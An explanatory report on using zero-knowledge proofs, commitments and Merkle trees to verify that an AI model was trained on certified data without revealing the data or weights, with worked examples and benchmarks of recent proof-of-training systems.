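# Can zero-knowledge proofs verify the provenance and integrity of AI training data without revealing the data?

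## What a proof about training data has to show

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. Cryptographers worked out the idea in the 1980s, and blockchain developers later turned it into widely used software. Applying it to machine-learning models is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. Some of this work concerns what models output, and some concerns which data a developer trained a model on and whether anyone outside the company can check.

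Suppose a hospital licenses patient records to a developer, which trains a diagnostic model on them and sells access to it. A regulator wants assurance that the model came from those records. The hospital is not allowed to release the records, and the developer regards the model as its most valuable property, so the regulator cannot simply examine both. Publishing the model could also harm the patients. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that cannot disclose its clinical model because the weights, the numbers set during training, may reveal protected health information.

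Outsiders must then rely on the developer's word. Iago Baumann, writing for the LexTech Institute in 2025, called this a dilemma for data protection authorities, who have to confirm that a system obeys the law without being able to inspect it. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes the same conflict under the EU AI Act, which requires systems to be auditable even though their data and models are confidential. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues note in *ZKBoost* (2026) that a dishonest provider today could ship a hand-made model, mix in unauthorised data or skip parts of the training without clients being able to tell.

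Hospitals already face disputes of roughly this kind. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reported a class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio for allegedly letting a vendor take recordings of patient conversations offsite and use them to improve the vendor's products. The same month, Weill Cornell Medicine disclosed an improper use of patient information in radiology AI research (Stempniak, 2026, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*).

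The regulator's request mixes provenance, which is where the data came from, with integrity, which is whether anyone has changed them since. Either can hold without the other. The developer could break integrity by secretly deleting every patient who died from genuine hospital records. Or it could buy a file from a data broker and leave it unaltered, so that the data have integrity but the wrong provenance. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends a signed, append-only record to trace origins and cryptographic hashes to detect alteration.

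Neither provenance nor integrity makes the data true. A record can be proven to come from a hospital and still contain a wrong diagnosis. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that cryptography can establish that a weather report came from a given website, but not that the report is accurate.

### Fixing the data in place

Integrity is easier to secure than provenance, and the basic tool is the hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 32 bytes for the common SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, a file that differs by one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows how to find two different files that give the same string. If the developer publishes the hash of the dataset before training, it cannot later present a different dataset as the original.

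A bare hash can still reveal the data, though. If an entry holds only a patient's blood group, anyone who sees the hash can hash all eight common groups and find the match. Mixing in a long, secret random number before hashing makes this guessing infeasible. The result is a commitment, a short public value that fixes the hidden data. To open it, the developer reveals the data and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that it matches. A good commitment is *hiding*, so the public value reveals nothing about the data, and *binding*, so the developer cannot find other data that fits the same value.

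A commitment binds the developer only to the data as it was when they committed to it. If the developer deleted dead patients' records on Monday and committed to the file on Tuesday, the commitment binds them to the doctored file.

A verifier who wants to check one record against a single hash of the whole dataset needs all the other records too. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. For eight records, the developer computes a commitment to each, L1 to L8, then hashes L1 with L2 to get N12, L3 with L4 to get N34, and so on. The developer keeps hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. That value, the Merkle root, commits to all eight records.

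```
                     root
                /            \
          N1234*              N5678
          /    \              /    \
       N12      N34        N56      N78*
       / \      / \        / \      / \
     L1   L2  L3   L4   L5*   L6  L7   L8
```

To prove that record 6 belongs to the dataset, the developer gives the verifier the record, its random number and the three hashes marked with asterisks (L5, N78 and N1234). The verifier, who already has the root, then takes these steps.

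1. Hash record 6 with its random number to get L6.
2. Hash L5 with L6 to get N56.
3. Hash N56 with N78 to get N5678.
4. Hash N1234 with N5678 and compare the result with the root.

If the two agree, record 6 was in the tree. To fake a proof for a record that was not there, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere along the path, which the hash function is designed to prevent. The list of hashes grows slowly with the size of the dataset, from 20 hashes for a million records to 30 for a billion, which is less than a kilobyte.

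*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling for public logs of website certificates, puts one byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without that difference, a cheat could join two inner hashes and present them as a record. The specification doesn't need the random numbers, because the certificates in those logs are public. Patient records do need them, because every proof gives the verifier a neighbour's hash. In the example, the verifier learns L5, and if L5 were a bare hash of a short record, checking patient 6's record would expose patient 5's.

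### Proving without showing

Even a careful Merkle proof reveals record 6 to the regulator. It also proves only that the record belongs to the dataset, while the regulator wants to know what the developer did with the records afterwards. Both problems call for a proof that can be checked without revealing the evidence behind it.

The international standard *Guidelines on privacy preservation based on zero-knowledge proofs* (ISO/IEC, February 2026) defines a zero-knowledge proof by three properties that cryptographers have used for decades. Completeness means that if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts it with overwhelming probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, a malicious prover has only a negligible chance of getting the verifier to accept it. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement.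 In the hospital case, the developer is the prover, and the verifier is the regulator, an auditor, or a doctor who uses the model.

A toy example from *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) illustrates how the last two can hold together. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The prover has a secret number, 7, and has published 13, the remainder of 2⁷ = 128. She wants to show that she knows the secret exponent that produces 13.

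She picks a random number, 3, and sends 2³ = 8. The verifier replies with a random challenge, 5. She answers with her random number plus the challenge times the secret, which is 3 + 5 × 7 = 38, or 5 modulo 11 (exponents repeat every 11 steps here). The verifier checks that 2 to the power of her answer equals her first message times 13 to the power of the challenge. Both 2⁵ and 8 × 13⁵ equal 9 modulo 23, so he accepts.

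The verifier has learned nothing he could not have written down alone. He could choose a challenge of 2 and an answer of 4 first, then work backwards to the opening message that fits them, which is 2. The record "2, 2, 4" passes the same check, and he can make it without the secret. Since anyone can fake a record this way, a real one carries no information about the secret number, 7. The only thing a faker cannot do is fix the opening message first and then answer whatever challenge arrives.

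The same exchange shows why a prover without the secret fails. If the verifier had sent the challenge 1 instead of 5, with the opening message still 8, the right answer would have been 10. Anyone who can give both answers can compute the secret by dividing the difference between the answers by the difference between the challenges, which gives 7 modulo 11. So a prover who doesn't know the secret can answer at most one challenge, and has to guess in advance which one the verifier will send. With 11 possible challenges, that works one time in 11. Real systems use numbers hundreds of bits long, which makes the chance negligible.

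A proof about training data has to show that the developer knows a dataset matching a given Merkle root, not just that one exists. A root is 32 bytes long and there are infinitely many possible datasets, so practically every root has some dataset that matches it. Proving that such a dataset exists would therefore tell a verifier nothing.

Cryptographers call the public part the statement and the private part the witness. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a public signing key: the key is a large number N, and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is N. For training, Melissaris and colleagues write the relation down exactly. The statement consists of two commitments, C_M to the model and C_D to the data. The witness consists of the model M, the dataset D and the random numbers r and ρ inside the commitments. The witness is valid if three equations hold:

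- C_M = Com(M; r)
- C_D = Com(D; ρ)
- M = Train(D)

The first two equations tie the proof to values the developer has already published. Nearly all the work is in proving the third. A proof of this relation is a proof of training. If the third equation is replaced with one in which the committed model gives a certain output for a certain input, the result is a proof of inference.

In the toy example, the prover and verifier exchange messages, which would be awkward for a regulator with thousands of models to check. To avoid this, the prover usually computes the challenge by hashing her own messages. She cannot predict the hash before she has fixed those messages, so it can replace the verifier's random challenge. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check at any time.

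If that file is also short and quick to check, no matter how long the computation it covers, it is a SNARK, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with feasible computing power. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a system whose proof for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model takes up less than 200 kilobytes, while the weights of such a model take up about 26 gigabytes at 16 bits each.

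A SNARK proof is short, but it may leak parts of its witness unless its designers add the zero-knowledge property, which makes it a zk-SNARK. Allen and colleagues complain that the blockchain industry blurs this distinction. Its "zk-rollups" compress batches of public transactions without using zero-knowledge. So a "zk" in a product's name is not evidence that a hospital's records would stay hidden.

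### Two kinds of arithmetic

Train(D) changes the weights of a model, which are the adjustable numbers in a long formula. The weights start at random values or at those of an earlier model. The training program runs a small batch of records through the formula and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. If a weight is 0.500, the slope of the error is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.498. The program repeats this with further batches, often many thousands of times. The final weights contain the accumulated effect of these changes but no readable copy of the records, so no one can read off the training data simply by looking at the model.

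The graphics processors (GPUs) that do this work use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a few significant digits after every operation. In the common 16-bit format, 2048 + 1 gives 2048, because 2049 does not fit. Adding 1 to 2048 twice therefore still gives 2048, while adding the two 1s together first gives 2050. Besides the order of additions, Melissaris and colleagues observe that hardware, compilers and rounding modes also affect the result. Two honest runs on the same data can end in slightly different weights, so a verifier has no unique correct run to check against.

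Proof systems need exact answers, so they work with whole numbers modulo a large prime, a structure called a finite field. Modulo 23, for example, 20 + 5 is 2, and one eighth is exactly 3, with no rounding, because 8 × 3 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. Exactness matters mainly because these systems translate a computation into polynomials, and a false step makes two polynomials differ that should be equal. Two different polynomials of degree d in one variable can agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and the field has 2²⁵⁶ elements, a verifier who tests a single random point will almost certainly see the difference. This test requires strict equality, because if it allowed small errors, a dishonest prover could hide a false step within the allowed error.

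To fit a model to this arithmetic, developers quantise it, which means rounding its numbers to a coarser scale, here to integers. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 0.498 becomes 498 and an input of 0.25 becomes 250. Their product is 124,500 on a scale of a million, and cutting it back to the original scale gives 124, or 0.124, where the exact answer is 0.1245. The proof has to cover that rounding and show that no intermediate value exceeded the prime and wrapped round to a small number. Melissaris and colleagues warn that a malicious prover could cause such an overflow on purpose to make a false model pass.

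Proof systems use much wider numbers than ordinary AI hardware. Xia and colleagues put the width at about 256 bits in one family of proof systems and 31 to 64 bits in newer ones, while AI chips are built for 8 and 16 bits. This mismatch also affects what a proof means. *ZKBoost* handles ensembles of decision trees, a fairly simple kind of model, and its integer version stays within 1% of the accuracy of the standard one. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves its claim about an integer copy of the weights. Strictly, the proof covers only that copy, so a developer who deploys the floating-point original is running a model similar but not identical to the certified one.

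Proofs may not always need exact arithmetic. In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) constructed what they believe are the first efficient interactive proofs in which both prover and verifier compute approximately. Their protocol accepts outputs close to the exact result and, with high probability, rejects those too far from it. The result is theoretical, and the proof systems built for machine learning so far use exact arithmetic.

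### Five claims

The statement "The model was trained on the hospital's records" contains at least five separate claims, and a developer's model could satisfy some of them but not others.

1. *The committed data are what their source issued.* The developer can compute a Merkle root over records that it invented. To rule this out the hospital has to sign the root. A digital signature, as Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) explain in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, takes a secret key to make and only a public key to check, so the developer cannot produce one in the hospital's name.
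2. *The weights result from the committed data.* This fails if the developer skipped half the records, used other settings than it declared, or took the weights from somewhere else entirely.
3. *Nothing else was used.* Exclusivity, the claim that no data other than the declared data shaped the model, fails if the developer also trained on a second hospital's files, or started from a model that had already absorbed them.
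4. *The answer came from those weights.* A developer could certify one model and serve another. Xia and colleagues mention the likely motive, which is that a smaller or more coarsely quantised model is cheaper to run.
5. *The proof reveals nothing more.* The regulator should learn that the other claims hold, and nothing else about the patients or the weights.

Different people need different claims from this list. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a doctor who asks a model about the life expectancy of breast cancer patients at one particular hospital. The answer should come from that hospital's authorised data, not from public sources. The doctor needs the first four claims, and the patients need the fifth. Baumann's legal examples rely on the third. People who have demanded erasure and publishers who hold copyrights want to know that a model did not use their data. A proof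 that the hospital's records were used does not by itself show that other data was left out.

The claims also differ in what they depend on. The second and fourth are about computations, which proof systems are designed to verify. The first depends on the hospital's signature, which comes from outside the proof system. Namazi and colleagues criticize earlier proofs of training for showing only that a procedure ran correctly on some committed data, without guaranteeing that the data came from an approved source.

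Researchers have proposed three ways to supply the evidence. The first is to prove the whole training run, with a zero-knowledge proof that covers every step from the starting weights and the committed data to the final model. The second is to prove a narrower claim about the data or the model. For instance, *ZKPROV* proves that the weights are bound to a dataset that the hospital signed, and *zkLLMPoT* proves that the weights reach a stated score on inputs that an auditor picks. The third is to record the run and check samples of it. *OVIG* (2026) puts Merkle roots of the dataset and the initial model on a ledger whose past entries nobody can alter unnoticed, and a committee then reruns parts of the training to check whether the results match the record.

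## Proving the whole training run

A good test score is weak evidence that a model was trained on a particular dataset, because many different datasets lead to weights that pass the same test. If a hospital tests a diagnostic model on its own patients to find out whether the model was trained on its records, a model trained on another hospital's records might do just as well. Only the training computation connects the weights to one particular dataset. Supporters of a full proof of training therefore conclude that the developer has to prove that computation, step by step, from the starting weights to the finished model.

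Inferring the training data from the finished model is unreliable. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg et al., 2025) cites research on membership inference, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. According to the paper, membership inference can neither reliably confirm nor rule out the use of a record. The paper therefore calls for developers to commit to the data and the procedure before training.

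Keeping a log of the run for others to check has a different weakness. *zkDL* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) notes that the security analysis of one such scheme, proof of learning, assumes a cheat who wants to use less computing power than honest training would take. A developer who wants to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers) may be willing to use more. Spot checks can also miss small deviations. If the developer slips one unapproved batch into a run of 10,000 steps, an auditor who rechecks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of catching it.

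The relation M = Train(D) leaves out the random choices that most training involves. With W for the weights and those choices included, it becomes

W = Train(D; seed),

while the commitments to the data and the weights stay as before.

Train is public and fixes the architecture, the loss function, the step sizes and the number of steps. The seed is a number from which the program derives its random choices. The relation does not cover where D came from, so it cannot replace a missing signature from the hospital.

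The equation breaks into T steps of the form

W_{t+1} = Update(W_t, B_t), where B_t = Sample(D; seed, t).

The training run starts from weights W_0, whose hash is public, and ends at W_T = W. The batches B_t and all the weights in between stay secret as part of the witness.

### One gradient step

Suppose a model uses one measurement, x, and two weights, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, to predict how many days a patient will stay in hospital. One patient has x = 2 and stayed 2 days.

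1. *Forward pass.* The model computes h = max(0, w₁x) = 1 and then the prediction w₂h = 3 days. The function max(0, z), called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.
2. *Loss.* Half the squared error is ½(3 − 2)² = 0.5.
3. *Backward pass.* The slope of the loss with respect to the prediction is 3 − 2 = 1. Working back from there, the slope for w₂ is 1 × h = 1, the slope for h is 1 × w₂ = 3, and the slope for w₁ is 3 × x = 6.
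4. *Update.* With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 3 − 0.01 × 1 = 2.99 and w₁ becomes 0.5 − 0.01 × 6 = 0.44.

The new prediction is 2.63 days, which is closer to the truth. The developer proves the step by committing to the intermediate values and showing that each follows from the ones before it. If the proof left out the backward pass, the developer could put any numbers it liked into the update.

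In a language model, most of these numbers become large matrices. In *VeriLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove steps of this kind for language models of up to 13 billion parameters. They found the backward pass harder to handle than the forward pass because it involves more functions that proof systems cannot express directly, including derivatives.

Most optimisers also carry information from one step to the next, which is one reason Allen and colleagues consider training much harder to prove than inference. AdamW, which is commonly used for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares. Akgül and colleagues include these averages in the proof. Otherwise, a developer could steer the weights by altering the averages, even with every batch in order.

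### Checking a product without computing it

Multiplying matrices takes up most of the work in a training step. Fortunately, checking a product is much easier than computing it, and the simplest check is due to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. Suppose the developer claims that

```
     A            B              C
  | 1  2 |     | 5  6 |      | 19  22 |
  | 3  4 |  ×  | 7  8 |  =   | 43  50 |
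```

The verifier picks two random numbers, say r = (2, 3). Multiplying B by r gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by the result gives (104, 236). Multiplying C by r also gives (104, 236), so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last number would have been 239 and the claim would have failed.

A wrong product differs from the true one in at least one row. The random numbers hide that difference with probability at most 1/p, where p is the size of the field. Liao and colleagues use a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, so in practice this never happens.

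For matrices with n rows and columns, the check takes 3n² multiplications, while the usual method of computing the product takes n³. The check is slower for two-by-two matrices, with 12 multiplications against 8, but for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns it takes about 50 million against 69 billion.

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to read A, B and C, which here contain the secret data and weights. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from around 1990, avoids this. It first turns each matrix into a formula. If rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, the formula A(i, k) = 1 + 2i + k gives the four entries of A. The formula also gives values where the matrix has no entry, such as A(2, 4) = 9. The formulas for the other two matrices are B(k, j) = 5 + 2k + j and C(i, j) = 19 + 24i + 3j + 4ij.

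If C is the true product, then C(i, j) = A(i, 0)B(0, j) + A(i, 1)B(1, j) for all i and j, including values outside the matrix's index range. The protocol tests this equation at a randomly chosen i and j.

1. The verifier picks i = 2 and j = 3. The developer answers that C(2, 3) = 100.
2. The developer sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k) × B(k, 3), which is 40 + 18k + 2k². The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
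3. The verifier picks k = 4 and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The developer answers that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. The verifier checks that 9 × 16 = 144.

With 51 in place of 50, C(2, 3) would be 106. The developer would then have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so checking at the random k in the third step almost certainly reveals that the polynomial is false.

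The verifier has used only one value from each matrix. The developer proves these values with a polynomial commitment, which fixes a whole formula and lets the developer prove its value at a single point. For matrices 4,096 wide, k is written as 12 binary digits, and the protocol runs for 12 rounds, one per digit. The exchange described here still leaks a little information because the polynomials depend on secret entries, so Liao and colleagues also hide the polynomials' values behind commitments.

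The prover benefits too. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a proof for the product of an *a*-by-*n* matrix and an *n*-by-*b* matrix. The number of equations the proof covers grows with *an* + *nb*, while computing the product takes *abn* multiplications. With *a* = 512 and *n* = *b* = 4,096, that is about 19 million equations against 8.6 billion multiplications, ignoring constant factors. The prover can also reuse its work on a weight matrix for later inputs, but this helps little in ordinary training, which changes the weights at every step.

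### Looking up everything else

Sumcheck works for sums and products. ReLU is neither, because it depends on whether a number is negative, and a finite field has no natural order. Modulo 23, for instance, −1 and 22 are the same number. A prover can break each number into bits and prove facts about the bits, but this is slow. In Sun and Zhang's tests of a general-purpose sumcheck prover, handling the bits took more than 90% of the proving time.

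Many newer systems use lookup tables instead. The verifier has a public table that lists every permitted input of a function with its correct output. The developer shows that each pair it used is in the table, without revealing the pairs.

Suppose the table contains 2, 3 and 5, and the developer's secret list is 2, 5, 2. The developer commits to the list and to how often it used each entry, which is twice, never and once. The verifier then picks a random number β, and the developer proves that

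1/(β+2) + 1/(β+5) + 1/(β+2) = 2/(β+2) + 0/(β+3) + 1/(β+5).

If the list contained a 4, the left side would include 1/(β+4), which no term on the right could cancel, so the equation would fail for almost every β. To look up pairs instead of single numbers, the developer combines input x and output y into one number, x + αy, where α is another random number from the verifier.

Tables have to stay small. Liao and colleagues use tables with 65,536 entries, far too few to cover the possible inputs to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Softmax uses exponentials, and in their system its inputs are scaled by a factor of about 2⁶⁴. They split each input into five digits and look up each digit in its own table. This works because exponentials turn sums into products, so e⁻⁵³ is e⁻⁵⁰ times e⁻³.

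### Joining thousands of steps

The proof described so far covers one training step. To prove a whole run, the developer also has to show that each step starts from the weights the previous step ended with. Each step's proof therefore includes commitments to the weights before and after the step, and the verifier checks that the ending commitment in one proof matches the starting commitment in the next. If the developer left out a step, the commitments would no longer match.

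A long training run produces many proofs. Each step proof from Akgül and colleagues takes up about 220 kilobytes, so 10,000 of them total about 2.2 gigabytes.

Recursion can combine these proofs into one. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so a developer can prove that it was done correctly. The developer checks the proofs of steps 1 and 2, checks that step 2 starts where step 1 ended, and produces a single proof that all these checks succeeded. Merging pairs turns 10,000 proofs into 5,000, then 2,500, and after 14 rounds into one. The final proof is about as short as each of the others, and a verifier who accepts it has indirectly checked them all.

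*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a system of this type called Kaizen. It extends the proof after every training step, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance how long to train. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps. However, the prover has to encode the checking of a proof in the proof system's own arithmetic, which adds computation. Kaizen is designed to reduce this computation and is 43 times faster than generic recursive proofs.

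Folding avoids much of that work by combining the claims before proving them. Suppose the developer claims that a secret list a adds up to 10 and a secret list b adds up to 7. The verifier picks a random number, 3, and the developer proves only that the list a + 3b adds up to 31. If either original claim is false, at most one random number would make the combined claim true. With a suitable commitment scheme, the verifier can compute the commitment to the combined list from the commitments to a and b. Training steps also contain products, and multiplying combined values produces cross terms, so the developer has to commit to a correction for those terms. The developer can fold in one training step after another and prove only the final claim.

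Akgül and colleagues merged 10,000 proofs of individual training steps into one in 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors. The final proof was 4.1 or 5.7 megabytes, depending on the proof system, and an ordinary laptop checked it in under 200 milliseconds.

### Seeds, batches and quotas

The order of the records affects the trained model. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards the value of each record. Training on 0 and then 10 leaves the weight at 5, but training on 10 and then 0 leaves it at 2.5. The data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so "the model trained on D" identifies a single model only if the order is fixed.

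A developer could exploit this by training with a thousand different seeds, keeping the model that happens to recommend its own company's drug most often, and proving that run. The proof would still be valid. To prevent this, the seed has to be fixed before training. The developer shouldn't choose it alone, because it may have tried other seeds in private before publishing one. A safer method is to derive the seed from the published commitments and a number that nobody could have known when they were published, such as the next day's lottery result.

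The protocol by Liao and colleagues has proof procedures for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, but none for choosing the batches. The protocol by Akgül and colleagues does cover that choice. Before training, the developer can register three values with an outside party: the commitment to the dataset, the hash of the starting weights and the hash of a document that lists all the settings. In their public mode, the seed and the step number determine which records go into each batch, and the verifier works out the same list and checks the Merkle paths.

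In the private mode, the developer hides the positions of the records and proves only that each one belongs to the dataset. This adds 6.4% to the proving time. The batch order then comes from a random number that the verifier never sees. The developer could still try different numbers until one gives a convenient order, unless the developer committed to the number beforehand and someone else helped to choose it.

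Once the proof covers the choice of batches, it can also enforce rules about them. In the system of Akgül and colleagues, each leaf of the Merkle tree includes the record's source and licence. Their quota rule for one pass through the data, called an epoch, is

Σ_t M e_t ≤ γ.

Here e_t is a list with a 1 for every record that step t used and a 0 for every other record. The matrix M assigns records to categories, and γ is the list of ceilings. Suppose records 1 and 2 are medical and records 3 and 4 are general. If one step uses records 1 and 3 and the next uses 2 and 4, the totals are two medical and two general. If the ceiling were one medical record, the developer could not produce a valid proof. The verifier learns that the totals are within the limits but not which records the developer used.

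In their tests, the ceilings included 12,000 general and 600 medical records per epoch, and they report no violations. The scope of those tests is unclear, because all the ceilings together allow 15,600 records per epoch, while 10,000 steps with their standard batch of 64 would use 640,000. The rule is sound, but it depends on the labels, so if somebody has marked a medical record as general, the proof counts it as general. Melissaris and colleagues suggest combining proofs of training with compliance rules in a similar way, for example to show that a developer left out copyrighted material.

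### What researchers have proved so far

Garg and colleagues defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in 2023 and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model with one weight per input. The same year, Sun and Zhang proved training steps for a 16-layer neural network with 200 million parameters, on batches of 128 small images. Proving each step took less than a minute and produced a proof of under 20 kilobytes. The speed came mainly from a special protocol for ReLU and from proving all the layers in parallel.

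Kaizen followed in 2024, proving training steps for a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image-recognition network, with batches of 16 images. Its first release took 22 minutes to prove each step, and *zkLLMPoT* reports about 15 minutes for a later release. That is slower than Sun and Zhang's system on a smaller network, but Kaizen also combined the steps into one short proof.

*zkLLMPoT* also cites a 2024 system for proving differentially private training, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. The proof must show, among other things, that the developer added the noise. Proving this kind of training could take about 100 hours for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images.

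These early systems dealt with image networks and simpler models. Newer work on language models mostly shrinks the task by proving fine-tuning instead of training from scratch. It relies on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correction can be the product of a 4,096-by-8 matrix and an 8-by-4,096 matrix, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. The proof doesn't cover the data used to train the frozen weights.

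Liao and colleagues tested six language models on a single A100 graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Proving one step on one text took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for the slowest model with 13 billion. The forward and backward passes took nearly all of this time, and the update took a fraction of a second. Committing to the weights took another 156 to 554 seconds, but the developer should not have to repeat that at every step for the frozen weights.

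They put the slowdown at roughly three orders of magnitude compared with ordinary fine-tuning. By their own figures, it is less for the smallest of the six models, at about 137 times, since a step takes 0.89 seconds without a proof and 122 seconds with one. However, they updated only one type of matrix in each layer and used a batch size of one.

Akgül and colleagues report much faster proofs, at 16.8 seconds per step for corrections of rank 8 (as in the example above) and 31.2 seconds for rank 16, on a server with two to four 80-gigabyte processors. They do not give the size of the underlying model in their account of the experiments, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from a better method.

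Their proof is also less strict, because it accepts each update within a small tolerance to allow for rounding and for approximations of functions like softmax. A dishonest developer could push a weight to the edge of the tolerance at every step, and over 10,000 steps these errors might add up. They acknowledge that loose tolerances weaken the guarantee. When they tested some cruder forms of cheating, such as a sudden jump in the step size, the proof failed at once. The approximations raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2 to 3%.

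Melissaris and colleagues used *ZKBoost* to prove complete training runs for ensembles of 100 decision trees, in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Each proof ran on a single processor thread and took 19 minutes for a breast cancer dataset with 569 patients and 53 minutes for a larger dataset on forests. The time hardly depends on the number of records but grows in proportion to the number of trees.

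The main drawback is that the prover and verifier have to stay connected throughout, and even the breast cancer proof required them to exchange 52 gigabytes. A proof of this kind also convinces only the verifier who took part. If a regulator runs the protocol with a developer, the hospital's doctors still have to trust the regulator.

| System | What one proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
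|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and Zhang, 2023 | One step, 200 million parameters, 128 images | Under 1 minute | Under 20 kB | – |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024 | All steps so far, 10 million parameters, 16 images per step | 15 to 22 minutes per step | 1.36 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| Akgül and colleagues, 2025 | Whole fine-tuning run, texts of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4.1 to 5.7 MB | Under 0.2 seconds |
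| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | One fine-tuning step, 3 to 13 billion parameters, one text | 122 to 249 seconds | 136 to 233 MB of commitments | 1.9 to 3.7 seconds |
| Melissaris and colleagues, 2026 | Whole training run, 100 trees | 19 to 53 minutes | 52 to 154 GB exchanged | During the exchange |

*ZKBoost* also complicates the claim that a developer has to prove the training process itself, because it verifies a model without repeating the training. It runs every record through each finished tree and checks that every branch splits the records in the best possible way. Melissaris and colleagues prove that a model passes these checks if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it. This is possible because the final model keeps the tree from each round of training. A neural network overwrites its weights at every step, so the final model doesn't contain the earlier ones.

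*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid proving every iteration, based on how close the model is to the optimum. For some simple models, including logistic regression with a standard penalty on large weights, each dataset has exactly one best set of weights, and weights close to it fit the data however they were found. Neural networks have many different good solutions, so this argument does not apply to them. Proving every step is therefore most justified for neural networks, where it also takes the most computation.

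A training run of 10,000 steps is modest for a neural network. Proving one would take 104 days at Kaizen's 15 minutes per step. It would take 29 days at the 249 seconds per step that Liao and colleagues needed for their slowest model, and the run would cover only 10,000 texts, because each step used one. Their system also produces a separate set of proofs for each step, so the verifier would need more than ten hours to check them all at 3.7 seconds per set. At the 16.8 seconds per step that Akgül and colleagues report for rank 8, the same number of steps would take just under two days.

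These figures are total machine time. A developer that saves the weights before each step can prove different steps on different machines, so 29 processors could cut the 29 days to about one, with the same total machine time. Training a large language model from scratch is a far bigger job than any of these runs, and *zkLLMPoT* describes proving every backward pass at that scale as impractical with current techniques.

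## Proving a narrower claim about the data or the model

A dispute about a model rarely depends on every step of its training. A patients' group may want to know whether a diagnostic model makes more mistakes for women than for men, and a hospital considering buying the model wants to know how well it predicts for new patients. The developer could prove the answer to either question from the finished weights, without proving the thousands of updates that produced them.

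Proving a claim about the finished weights takes much less computation than proving the full training run, because the proving time doesn't depend on the number of training steps. It also works when the developer kept no record of the run. It can be more useful to a buyer too, since a developer can follow the declared procedure exactly, on genuine data, and still end up with a bad model.

Other ways of settling such disputes are expensive or awkward. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* that the two sides often have no auditor they both trust. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute on data they keep hidden from each other, but it needs a great deal of communication if some of them may cheat. They roughly estimate that training an eight-layer image network this way could take up to 5 petabytes of traffic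 and cost $450,000 in cloud fees.

### Scoring a committed model

The simplest narrow claim is a test score. The developer commits to the weights W and proves that

v = L(f(W, S)),

where S is a set of test questions or texts, f(W, S) is the model's output on them, and L turns that output into a score v. The verifier sees S, L, v and the commitment, while W stays secret. The training data do not appear anywhere in this equation.

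In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built certificates of this kind from a separate proof for each test question. Every proof contains the same hash of the weights, so the developer can't switch to a better model for the hard questions. The developer can publish all the answers or add another proof that reveals only the overall score. Publishing only the score keeps competitors from using the answers to copy the model, but it can also hide faults. A face-recognition model could earn a certificate for high average accuracy while being much more accurate on white and male faces than on others.

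In 2024, such proofs were practical only for tiny models. South and colleagues needed 3 seconds to generate a proof per answer for an image network with 20,000 parameters, but 46 minutes for a single token (a word or part of a word) for a language model with 250,000 parameters. Two years later, *zkLLMPoT* reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, on a text of 512 tokens. Checking a proof takes less than half a second.

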